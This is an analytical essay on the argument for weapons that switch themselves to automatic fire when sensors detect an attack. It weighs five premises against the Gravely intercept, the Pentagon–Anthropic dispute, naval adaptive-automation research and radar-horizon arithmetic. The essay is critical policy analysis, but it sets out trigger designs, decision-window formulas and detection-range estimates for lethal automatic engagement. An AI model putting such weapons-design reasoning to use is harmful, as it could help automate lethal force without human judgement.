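# The machine-speed argument for threat-triggered weapon autonomy, and its critics

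## What is the machine-speed argument, and who makes it?

The machine-speed argument starts from the claim that some attacks arrive faster than people can decide how to respond. It usually concludes that the weapons meant to stop those attacks should fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot. A stronger version concludes that a weapon system should switch itself to automatic fire when its sensors detect such an attack. American officials, officers and commentators have publicly argued for the weaker version since at least 2019, mostly citing drone swarms and hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound). Few of them have spelled out the stronger version.

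On January 30, 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had launched into the Red Sea. US destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. This one came within a nautical mile, as a defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), before the ship's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that serves as the last line of defence, stopped it. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a missile would reach the ship in about forty seconds from eight miles away and about five seconds from one mile.

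The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) pointed out that US Central Command did not specify whether Gravely was the target. The official declined to explain why the crew had used the gun when the ship carries missiles with a far longer reach, and did not make clear whether the Phalanx fired by itself or on a sailor's order. The Phalanx can fire by itself. According to a 2019 description by the Center for Public Integrity, one radar searches continuously, the gun opens fire when an object's movement matches a pattern in a stored library of threats, and a second radar follows the bullets so that the system can correct its aim, all without human intervention.

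In automatic mode, the system selects targets and fires at them without a person approving each shot. Engagement authority is the power to decide to fire on a particular target. People can keep that authority even if the weapon is able to fire automatically. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit them to a semi-autonomous role, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

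A system can enter automatic mode in two ways. In an operator-invoked shift, a person orders the change, perhaps hours before any missile appears. In a system-invoked shift, the system makes the change when a preset condition, called the trigger, is met, such as when a hostile object that nobody has engaged comes within a certain range. Threat-triggered autonomy, or self-switching for short, is a design that allows a system-invoked shift when sensors report a defined kind of attack.

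A weapon can fire automatically without having switched itself into automatic mode. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, lists several older automatic weapons in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, among them the Captor, a sea mine that the United States fielded in 1979. The Captor held a torpedo on the seabed and released it once onboard sensors confirmed a designated target in range. No person approved the shot, but the people who laid and armed the mine had already put it in automatic mode.

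The more common military terms do not capture this difference. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, distinguish between a human "in the loop", who has complete control to start or stop the automation, a human "on the loop", who controls only its planning, and a human out of the loop altogether. These terms describe how people and machine divide the work at a given moment, but not who changes that division, which is the issue in self-switching.

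### The five premises

To reach the conclusion that a system should be allowed to switch itself, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some attacks leave less time than people need to decide.
2. Automatic fire can answer within that time.
3. Commanders cannot count on people having enabled automatic fire beforehand.
4. The system can recognise such an attack well enough.
5. Wrong, staged or escalatory switches would do less harm than the losses that the design prevents.

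The first premise concerns the decision window, which is the time between when the crew has detected and tracked an object and the last moment at which firing can still work. Reflexes are rarely the constraint. People react to something they see in about a quarter of a second, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and even Gravely's five seconds is twenty times as long. Crews need the time to work out what the object is, whether it is inbound, whether it is hostile and which weapon to use. CBS News reported that sailors in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what, and Task & Purpose similarly reported that the team on the destroyer USS Carney had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and choose a response. These reports support the claim that windows are short, but they also count somewhat against the claim that people cannot use them, since alert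 crews with rehearsed procedures repeatedly did decide in seconds under severe pressure. Proponents therefore have to show that the premise holds for particular attacks with particular warning times, rather than appeal to the pace of modern war in general.

Suppose that it does hold for some attack, and that a gun or interceptor can respond in time. Then the weapon should be in automatic mode when the attack comes, but this doesn't settle who should put it in that mode. A captain who enters dangerous waters can order automatic fire in the morning and cancel it in the evening, and during that time the gun will be as fast as one that switches itself to automatic. Only the third premise rules this out. Its defender must show that people will sometimes fail to switch modes in time, because the attack surprises them or because they have good reason to keep automatic mode off until the last moment,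 such as friendly aircraft nearby. The defender must also show why a trigger is better than leaving automatic mode on throughout.

The fourth premise then matters more than it would for an ordinary automatic weapon. Every automatic gun has to pick out targets, and Phalanx does so by comparing movements with its library. But a person who orders the automatic mode has first judged whether there is a war on, whether airliners use the route, and whether an ally is exercising over the horizon. In a system-invoked shift, no person makes that judgement at the time, so it goes unmade unless the trigger condition covers it in advance.

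The fifth premise is a comparison, and it can fail even if the other four hold. A trigger that works almost every time may still not be worth using if attacks are rare and an occasional mistake brings down an airliner. A much cruder trigger may be acceptable where the incoming weapon is the only thing nearby that it could hit.

### The case for automatic fire

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump and the architect of its push into artificial intelligence. "At what point is the human an impediment?" he asked in an interview that the Center for Public Integrity published in September 2019. A human cannot keep up with war at machine speed, he said, "so you've got to delegate to machines." He was asserting premises 1 and 2. Work also recalled that in 2015 systems from Google and Microsoft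 labelled a standard collection of photographs with an error rate below 5 percent, against 5.1 percent for people. Pentagon officials took this as evidence that machines could be better than humans at detecting objects. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who had begun that collection, cautioned that the result held for that particular task with that particular data. Telling a hostile missile from a friendly aircraft on radar is a different task that uses different data.

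Work's case for delegation had limits that the slogan about impediments leaves out. He did not ask for machines that decide when to take over. He expected machines to make mistakes, wanted them tested until they could be trusted, and said he knew of nobody in the military who was trying to remove people entirely from lethal decisions. In August 2019 he had warned that the real danger was a computer that processes intelligence and orders humans to fire, above all to fire nuclear missiles (Breaking Defense, 2019).

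In the same 2019 investigation, Rear Admiral David Hahn, then head of the Office of Naval Research, defended automatic weapons generally with an analogy that also fits self-switching. He had served aboard a nuclear submarine, where the crew supervised the reactor and relied on the machine to stop the chain reaction when they were too slow. A reactor that shuts itself down has made a system-invoked shift, and hardly anyone objects to it. The comparison weakens at premise 5, because a submarine loses some power for a while after an unnecessary shutdown and people can restart the reactor, but nobody can take back a burst of fire at the wrong aircraft.

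Hammes makes perhaps the most forthright moral case. In 2023 he argued that democracies have a duty to field autonomous weapons because thousands of drones may soon be in the air at once, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and because sending citizens to war without the means to win is unethical. He also wrote that a human operator must activate each of these weapons, and he answered critics partly by arguing that commanders and operators remain responsible because a person starts the process. Self-switching would remove that human step, or at least move it back to whoever approved the trigger. Hammes's defence of autonomy therefore does not directly support premise 3, and his account of responsibility would need revision to cover a system that activates itself.

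Cowen, a psychologist, and Williams, a retired US Navy captain, come closer to addressing shifts between modes. They propose "variable autonomy" as a way to adapt existing command systems to hypersonic weapons, where response times approach zero. The operator would still actively consent to each step, except when almost no time remains. A trigger might fit within that exception. But in the automatic mode change they describe in most detail, the system would warn the operator and reduce its own automation when conditions exceed what the automation can handle. This is meant to keep a "brittle" program, one that breaks suddenly and without warning, from setting off a chain of failures.

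A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives a different reason for taking people out of some decisions. It argues that as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed, and an adversary willing to do without that step will be faster by orders of magnitude. It also argues that a reviewer who cannot check the machine's reasoning in the time allowed ends up approving whatever appears on the screen, which adds delay and no safety. This is a serious challenge to anyone who considers a nominal human check sufficient protection. The article acknowledges that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems does not yet exist, and it treats lethal force as a harder case than cyber defence. However, it mixes the claim that a missile will arrive before anyone can decide with the claim that the side with the slower cycle loses the campaign. The five premises need the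 first claim. The second may be a reason to automate a great deal of staff work and targeting, but it does not identify any attack that should trigger automatic fire.

A few writers go further. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance has claimed that current AI is more than capable of monitoring global launch-warning systems and responding to incoming existential threats without an order. This claim of capability comes from an advocacy group. The Alliance includes "counterstrike responsibility" in the AI's role, which means firing at the attacker, a much larger step than shooting down a missile.

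### The 90-second missile and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the argument became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had been renegotiating the terms on which the military used Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

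Michael tested the weapons exception with a scenario. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarised it in March 2026 as the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael described a narrower scenario on the podcast itself, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). The 90 seconds run until the missile "separates" and releases decoys, after which the defender no longer knows which object carries the payload. The figure is therefore the time left for a favourable shot from space, not the time to impact. Whether any real missile fits this description depends on flight physics.

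Michael went beyond premises 1 and 2. He argued that a human might be unable to tell the target from the decoys by eye, which is a claim about recognition, and that mistakes would do little harm because the engagement takes place in space against something that is trying to hit you. He said the military would accept less risk in a densely populated area. This is premise 5, and he was right to argue it case by case. He then asked who could oppose a laser that autonomously takes down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. The example is persuasive about automatic fire but much less so about self-switching, since whoever is in charge of the base can turn the laser on before the soldiers go to bed.

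The two sides give incompatible accounts of how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the missile scenario in early December 2025. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei's answer was that the Pentagon should check with the company in the midst of the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael repeated his side on the podcast in March, saying that Amodei had answered "just call me if you need another exception" in front of some 20 people.

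No public record settles which version is right, but the accounts agree that neither side insisted on a person approving each shot at an incoming missile. Michael himself said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years, so any list of exceptions would be incomplete. The two sides disagreed over whether permission should be general or specific, who should grant it, and how reliable the technology is. Amodei wrote in the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, of February 26, 2026, that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. This disputes premise 4 for frontier AI systems, but not for Phalanx, which has worked from radar and a library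 of threats for decades.

After the negotiation failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut the company off from defence work. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Anthropic vowed to sue.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

During that dispute, the Pentagon was revising its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. It approved the new text in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg News described it in a June report that NDTV carried. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon writes that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." It envisions moving from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates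 them "with human monitoring."

The word "initiates" brings the doctrine closer to self-switching than most of the statements above, though it still falls some way short. The sentence is conditional, and it combines the argument about reaction time with the argument about keeping up with rivals. It also covers all targeting, including offensive strikes, where an attacker often has hours or days to choose. None of the passages Bloomberg quoted defines a trigger or names an attack that would justify one. The same document cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines to address them, but does not provide any.

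Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets." This can be consistent with the doctrine if the reply describes the present and the doctrine is a forecast. It is harder to reconcile with Phalanx, unless the official did not count an automatic gun as AI or its fire as a critical operational decision. Existing policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase loose enough to cover much automatic defence.

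### The main objections

Critics of self-switching raise three objections, the first against premise 4 and the others against premise 5. The first is that systems do not recognize attacks reliably. In a case that Paul Scharre retells in *Army of None*, sunlight reflecting off cloud tops led Soviet satellites to report a missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had little more than a gut feeling that the alarm was false. The second is that an adversary could trigger the automatic mode by staging the signs of an attack, so that the system fires at a moment or a target of the adversary's choosing. The third is that automatic fire could start or widen a conflict before any leader has decided to fight. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) raised this danger alongside Work's own case for AI, warning that speed itself makes a conflict more likely to spin out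 of control.

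## How would a weapon system switch itself to automatic fire?

The engineering behind a self-switching weapon comes from adaptive automation, the design of systems that shift work between a person and a machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, trace the idea to a 1976 publication by the engineer William Rouse. The aim was to take work from pilots when they had too much to do and return it when they were less busy, because people with too little to do also lose track of what is going on. Rouse later recalled that the first pilots to hear about the idea reacted with responses ranging from thoughtful caution to ridicule.

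Designers traditionally divided the work between human and machine once, before anyone used the system. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists three ways to do this: give each function to whichever does it better, automate everything possible, or pick the most economical arrangement. Adaptive automation leaves part of the division open until the system is running, so either the operator or the system has to invoke each change. Some researchers prefer the word "adaptable" when the operator does.

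### Five kinds of trigger

The most detailed naval work on triggers comes from the Netherlands. In their 2009 book chapter *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe five kinds of trigger.

A critical event is something in the outside world that endangers the mission. Software watches for it continuously and reassigns tasks when it occurs.

A drop in operator performance can also trigger the switch. Laboratories usually measure performance with an artificial second task, but nobody could add one to the work of a warship's command centre, so the measure has to come from the real job. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, tried this on recordings of Dutch naval officers acknowledging signals from a simulated combat system. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average, with a standard error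 of 3 seconds, so their model would have called for more automation once the response time reached 35.9 seconds. They concluded that the measure needed support from other information, partly because signals were infrequent. It is also slow for missile defence, since the missile that approached USS Gravely would have flown nearly seven miles in 35.9 seconds.

Physiological triggers use signs such as the operator's heart rate or brain activity. These signs come late because the body reacts after the workload has risen, and a strained operator may still be succeeding through extra effort.

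Models of the operator estimate how much work a situation imposes. The Dutch researchers used one by Mark Neerincx with three factors: the share of time a person is busy (which should stay below 70 to 80 percent), the difficulty of the thinking, and the number of switches between tasks. A model can also predict future workload, for example by counting the tracks about to enter an operator's sector.

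Hybrid triggers combine several of these methods, so that one can make up for the ambiguities of another.

Only the critical-event measure is based on the attack; the rest are based on the crew, who may be rested and idle when a missile appears. Threat-triggered autonomy therefore needs a critical event, either alone or within a hybrid. But a critical event does not have to lead to automatic fire. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish "emergency logic", in which the system carries out a response without the pilot, from "executive logic", in which it prepares the response and leaves the final decision to the pilot. A ship with executive logic could select and prepare an interceptor while an officer decides whether to fire. This would recover some of the lost time while leaving the decision to fire with the officer.

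### The Dutch naval design

A warship's combat management system combines sensor readings into tracks, one for each detected object. De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work of identifying and engaging these objects between officer and machine by track as well as by task. The machine could identify twenty airliners while an officer concentrates on one unusual object.

The machine and the operator each build a complete picture. The system stores their conclusions about a track separately, and the machine keeps calculating even when the operator is handling the same track. Four levels of automation determine what happens to the machine's conclusions. The right-hand column below applies each level to firing at a missile.

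| Level | Use of the machine's picture | Effect when a missile approaches |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | The operator can call it up | The operator may look at the machine's assessment, and decides |
| CONSENT | The machine compares both pictures and signals differences | The operator receives a warning, and decides |
| VETO | The machine acts on its own picture and alerts the operator | The system fires unless the operator stops it |
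| SYSTEM | The machine takes over the task entirely | The system fires without giving the operator that chance |

Automatic mode begins at VETO, where the weapon fires unless a person intervenes. With five seconds left, that person may have no real chance to do so. At CONSENT and below, nothing fires unless a person acts.

Work can move up these levels for two reasons. In "global aiding", the machine relieves an overloaded operator by taking over the tasks that the operator can give up with the least loss of awareness, and returns them when the workload falls. "Local aiding" is a backup for a single track that needs attention soon. Even an operator who is not overloaded may neglect such a track after being distracted or dismissing the object earlier, or while putting off a decision with serious consequences.

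For local aiding, the designers start from the minimum time needed to act and usually convert it into a distance from the ship. One example is a hostile missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain range, and another is a track that is still unidentified when it crosses an "identification safety range". They also suggest a weapon's minimum range, inside which the weapon no longer works.

A companion article, *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009), proposes limiting automation through "working agreements", in which the user sets the lowest and highest permitted levels in advance. If a captain capped engagement at CONSENT, a missile crossing the critical range would produce only a warning.

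### One missile, from detection to the shift and back

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of the missile that approached Gravely. It will arrive in 100 seconds. Suppose the identification safety range is 20 kilometres and the critical range for an unengaged missile is 9 kilometres. These figures are invented, since real ones depend on the speed of the threat and the reach of the defences.

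1. At 30 kilometres, the system joins the radar returns into a track. The operator is busy with an unidentified boat, so in the operator's picture the track is still "pending". From its speed, height and course, the machine classifies it as a hostile missile. The two pictures differ, and the operator receives a signal.
2. After 33 seconds, the track crosses 20 kilometres and the operator has still not identified it. The first trigger operates, and identification of this one track passes to the machine. Its label, "hostile", now stands. Engagement remains with the operator.
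3. After another 37 seconds, the missile crosses 9 kilometres. It is hostile, nobody has engaged it, and 30 seconds remain. The second trigger moves engagement of this track to the machine. If the working agreement allows VETO, an alarm sounds and the system fires unless the operator stops it.
4. An interceptor destroys the missile and the track ends. No other track meets the condition, so engagement returns to the operator.

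Two parts of this example are assumptions. De Greef and Arciszewski do not specify whether local aiding should move a task to VETO or to SYSTEM. They say that global aiding should recede in quiet periods but give no equivalent rule for local aiding.

A designer also has to decide whose label can trigger the shift to automatic fire. In step 3, the machine assigned the label "hostile". If the trigger required the operator's label, it would not have worked for a missile the operator had overlooked, which is the case local aiding is meant to cover. If the machine's label is enough, the system would also fire on an airliner that the machine had misidentified before the operator got to it. It would do so even if the operator had spoken to the aircraft and marked it neutral. A designer could block the shift whenever the operator has entered an identity, but the ship would then lose its automatic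 backup whenever the operator is wrong.

### What the experiments tested

De Greef and Arciszewski report two experiments. In the first, 18 university students worked at a simplified naval workstation. They had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles, and use weapons against any that dived toward the ship. Each student completed three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved hostilely. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload from one to five. The ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next (the analysis covers 17 students, because a logging fault lost one student's data). This supports using the number and type of tracks to estimate workload, but the experiment had no adaptive mode, so it gives no evidence about switching.

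The second experiment compared an adaptive mode with a non-adaptive one. Four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy defended a simulated ship in four scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Two scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smuggling in civilian surroundings, with a possible terrorist attack. Performance was clearly better in the adaptive mode, but reported workload and trust did not differ. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a later journal article on what appears to be the same evaluation, reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 percent, rising to 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, and no negative side effects.

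Those gains are large, but they come from only eight people. They also came mainly from global aiding, because the triggers in the second experiment relied mostly on the operators' performance and less on estimates of their workload. Neither experiment tested unsupervised lethal fire against deceptive targets, so they do not show that a system that helps officers get through a backlog of identifications can safely take over the decision to shoot.

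The runs without adaptive automation bear more directly on the machine-speed argument. In the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks, the officers and assistants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting, but they did not report a higher workload. According to the researchers, the participants kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk outside it. One participant admitted that his workload rating should have been five much of the time, because he had not got all the work done.

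So people can fall behind without feeling overloaded, and if a system helps only when they ask, the help may come too late. This somewhat supports premise 3, although the experiment did not test whether anyone would have enabled automatic fire beforehand. The participants also neglected the more distant contacts first. They could lose early warning of a missile that way, but they were still watching the nearer area, which it would have to cross last.

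### A crew that is already coping

Planners can tie a critical-event trigger closely to military doctrine, but its known weakness is that it responds to the event in the same way whether the operator is overwhelmed or fully in control. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as the trade-off for its simplicity. For example, an officer may have seen the missile and be holding fire until a friendly helicopter is clear. A trigger based on range cannot distinguish this officer from one who has seen nothing, because in both cases the track is hostile, close and unengaged.

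A hybrid trigger combines information about the situation with information about the operator. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, a 2013 paper by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, describes a simulation in which one person supervised five drones among eighteen hazard areas. The system combined the time left before a drone reached a hazard with eye-tracking data on where the person had been looking. If it predicted that the person would fail to act, it flashed the hazard on the screen. In an earlier study, such cues had cut errors by more than half.

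The researchers then compared the hybrid with cues triggered by the critical event alone. The event-only cues came earlier than the hybrid's, and people made more memory and planning errors with them, such as seeing the problem, turning to something else and not coming back in time. With the hybrid, people made more perceptual errors, such as not noticing the danger soon enough. In all cases the automation only drew attention to a hazard, and the person still had to steer the drone.

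A weapon could use the same method by switching to automatic fire only if a missile had crossed the critical range and nobody had looked at its track. That would avoid some unnecessary switches, but an eye tracker and a predictive model would also have to work in the last half-minute. Someone looking at the track may also still be unable to decide what to do.

### Who should hold authority when time is short?

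Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on risk and human-machine systems, has made the main theoretical case for machine-initiated shifts of authority. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to defend such shifts, and argues that whether a human must have final authority over automation, as designers commonly hold, depends on the context. Inagaki's *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations* argues that these shifts may be indispensable for safety even in a system designed around people. One of his earlier models concerned aircraft takeoff, when a crew may have only moments to decide whether to stop.

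A simplified model, which is not Inagaki's own, shows the logic of such a comparison. An alarm reporting an attack is correct with probability *p*. A person approves fire in time with probability *a* if the attack is real, and approves fire with probability *b* if the alarm is false. Let *M* be the loss from failing to fire at a real attack and *W* the loss from a wrongful engagement, and assume that every shot hits.

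- If the machine fires at every alarm, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*.
- If the person decides, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *a*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*bW*.

The machine does better when (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*W* is smaller than *p*(1 − *a*)*M*. Suppose the person catches half of the real attacks (*a* = 0.5) and approves firing on a fifth of the false alarms (*b* = 0.2). If 99 percent of alarms are correct (*p* = 0.99), the machine does better as long as a wrongful engagement is less than about 62 times as bad as a missed attack. If only half are correct (*p* = 0.5), that limit falls to about two-thirds as bad.

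As the available time shrinks to zero, the person can no longer approve anything, and both *a* and *b* fall to zero. The machine then does better only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *W*/*M*, which means the odds that the alarm is correct must exceed the ratio of the two losses. If shooting down an airliner is 100 times as bad as failing to fire at a missile, there must be more than 100 correct alarms for every false one. A lack of time is therefore not enough to justify automatic fire, because the alarm must still be reliable enough for the stakes. The comparison also leaves out the commander who enables automatic fire before any alarm, so it cannot establish premise 3.

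A wrong decision during takeoff mainly endangers the people aboard the aircraft, whereas a wrongful engagement may kill people who have nothing to do with the ship. Crew acceptance is another difficulty. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) consider such shifts necessary and effective for safety but caution that it is not obvious that people will accept them.

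### What the designer has to fix

Before a weapon could switch itself, its designers and commanders would have to settle at least six matters:

1. The threshold: the range, speed or time to impact that causes the shift, and whose identification of the track counts.
2. The number of sensors that must agree.
3. The warning to the crew: its form, how long before firing it comes, and whether silence counts as approval.
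4. The scope of fire: only the track that met the condition, or every track that resembles it, and with which weapons.
5. The duration: one shot, one engagement or a set number of minutes.
6. The return to manual control: whether it happens automatically or a person must order it, and what happens if another missile appears in the meantime.

Most of these choices reduce one kind of error but increase another. Suppose each of two sensors detects 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly reports one harmless object in 1,000. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false reports to one in a million but lowers detection to about 90 percent. If the same decoy or patch of weather can fool both sensors, the protection against false reports is much weaker.

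Warnings also have drawbacks. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators performed several simulated flight tasks at once while software handed some of the work to automation. The pilots understood the situation better and their trust was better calibrated when these handoffs were voluntary than when the software forced them. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased workload, and combining them with forced handoffs gave the worst results overall. A weapon that switches itself to automatic fire also forces a handoff. The aviators were not defending against missiles, but the result counts against assuming that a fuller on-screen explanation will make a sudden shift easier to handle.

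A weapon system could switch to automatic fire by treating an operator's silence as approval. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for uncrewed naval boats. Routine manoeuvres would run automatically, while safety-critical or escalatory actions would need human approval. The crew could also lock critical tasks before a mission, so that nobody could switch them to autonomous execution during it. Yet in the detailed design, "human-approved" execution also goes ahead when a visible countdown expires without a veto. De Greef and Arciszewski call this VETO, and for a weapon it would be automatic fire. The design is still a concept, which four naval experts have assessed in two pairs. The paper warns that changeable modes may leave operators unsure who is in control.

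### Which fielded systems switch themselves?

None of the fielded systems discussed so far is known to switch itself from manual to automatic fire. People armed the Captor mine before it could act, and nothing in published descriptions of Phalanx indicates that the gun enters automatic mode by itself.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, comes closer to switching itself to automatic fire. As Parasuraman and colleagues described it in 1992, the ship's commander sets "doctrine", a set of rules for the current environment. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, an event such as an enemy aircraft reaching a specified range causes the system to start preparing a missile automatically, but the operator presses the fire button. In fully automated mode, the weapons fire without an operator, but under rules that a commander has already put in force.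 Designers kept the rules few so that planners could understand their consequences, but the researchers warned that the rules might still interact in unforeseen ways. The current system may work differently.

Arciszewski and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the literature contained no examples of adaptive automation in operational settings. This is consistent with the description of Aegis only if adaptive automation means automation that responds to its operators' needs, which the Aegis rules did not do.

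Aegis-style doctrine and self-switching differ only slightly. In the narrowest self-switching design, the trigger allows fire only at the missile that crossed the critical range, and control returns to the crew as soon as that engagement ends. A system already in automatic mode would behave identically if it had a rule to fire only at unengaged missiles inside that range. The two designs behave differently if the trigger also allows fire at other tracks or leaves automatic mode on afterwards. They also differ if the trigger is active by default, because the ship can then fire at a time and place for which no commander has approved the rule.

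## How much time does a fast missile leave?

A missile's speed does not by itself determine how long a crew has to decide. A slow missile that comes into view close to a ship can leave less time than a fast one that comes into view far away. Some of the time also goes on building a track and on the interceptor's flight. The decision window is what remains:

*W* = *D*/*v* − *T* − *F* − *R*/*v*

- *W* is the decision window, in seconds.
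- *D* is the distance at which the defender's sensors first detect the missile.
- *v* is the missile's speed, so *D*/*v* is the time from detection to impact.
- *T* is the time the system needs to turn the first detections into a track.
- *F* is the interceptor's flight time, from launch to the point where it meets the missile.
- *R* is the minimum engagement range, the shortest distance from the ship at which the interceptor still works. The missile covers that last stretch in *R*/*v* seconds, which the defender cannot use.

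The equation assumes that the missile flies straight at the ship at a constant speed. Automatic fire makes the difference only when *W* is above zero but shorter than the time people need. With more time, a person can approve the shot. If *W* is below zero, even an instant decision comes too late because tracking and interceptor flight alone take too long. Premise 2 then fails, and the ship needs a better sensor or a faster interceptor.

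### What a radar can see

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it is close. The usual formula for the greatest distance at which a radar can see an object is:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

Both heights are in metres. The formula comes from Pythagoras' theorem, with the Earth's radius increased by a third because air bends radio waves downward.

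Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile flies 5 metres above it. The missile comes over the radar's horizon about 28 kilometres away. At Mach 0.9, or nine-tenths of the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 90 seconds later. At 1 kilometre a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it takes about 28 seconds.

A rocket carries a hypersonic glider to the edge of space, and the glider then flies without power through the upper atmosphere. If it is 25 kilometres up, the same radar has a line of sight to it from about 670 kilometres away. Late in its flight it may have slowed to 1.7 kilometres a second, and at that speed it would take more than six minutes to reach the ship. The ship would have over four times as long to respond as it has against the Mach 0.9 missile, even though the glider flies over five times as fast.

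| Missile | Speed (km/s) | Height | Radar horizon | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 0.31 | 5 m | 28 km | 90 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 1.0 | 5 m | 28 km | 28 s |
| Glider, late in flight | 1.7 | 25 km | 670 km | 6.6 min |
| Glider, partly slowed | 3.5 | 37 km | 810 km | 3.9 min |
| Glider, start of glide | 6.0 | 50 km | 940 km | 2.6 min |

The glider speeds and heights are close to those calculated in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021). A glider sinks as it slows, because it needs denser air to hold it up. Even the fastest glider in the table leaves more time than a much slower sea-skimmer.

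Detection range can therefore matter more than speed, and a defender can extend it. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the sea-skimmer from about 400 kilometres. The faster version would then arrive nearly seven minutes after detection instead of 28 seconds, provided the aircraft is on station and can send the missile's track to the ship.

These distances are upper limits. Air bends radio waves mostly at low altitude, so the formula overestimates the horizon for a target 25 kilometres up. With no bending, the constant is 3.57 and the glider's horizon shrinks to about 580 kilometres. The radar must also be powerful enough to detect the target. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object that reflects one-sixteenth as much energy can be detected only at half the distance. Reflections from waves can hide a sea-skimmer, and the layer of hot,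 electrically charged gas around a glider may change how well it reflects radar. Tracy and Wright put the practical limit for ground radar against a glider at a few hundred kilometres.

The full equation gives a shorter decision window. Suppose that tracking takes 10 seconds and that an interceptor averaging 700 metres a second must hit the sea-skimmer at least 2 kilometres from the ship. The window is then about 70 seconds for the subsonic missile and 13 seconds for the supersonic one. A captain who wants room for a second shot might plan the first hit at 10 kilometres. That leaves 33 seconds against the subsonic missile, but for the supersonic one *W* falls to about minus 7 seconds, so neither a person nor a computer could make the early shot.

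For the slowed glider, suppose the radar first detects it at 300 kilometres and an interceptor averaging 1.5 kilometres a second must meet it 30 kilometres out. About two minutes remain for a decision. If the radar could use the full 580 kilometres, about five minutes would remain. (The tracking times, interceptor speeds and intercept distances are illustrative, since navies do not publish the real ones.)

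### Do hypersonic missiles shorten warning?

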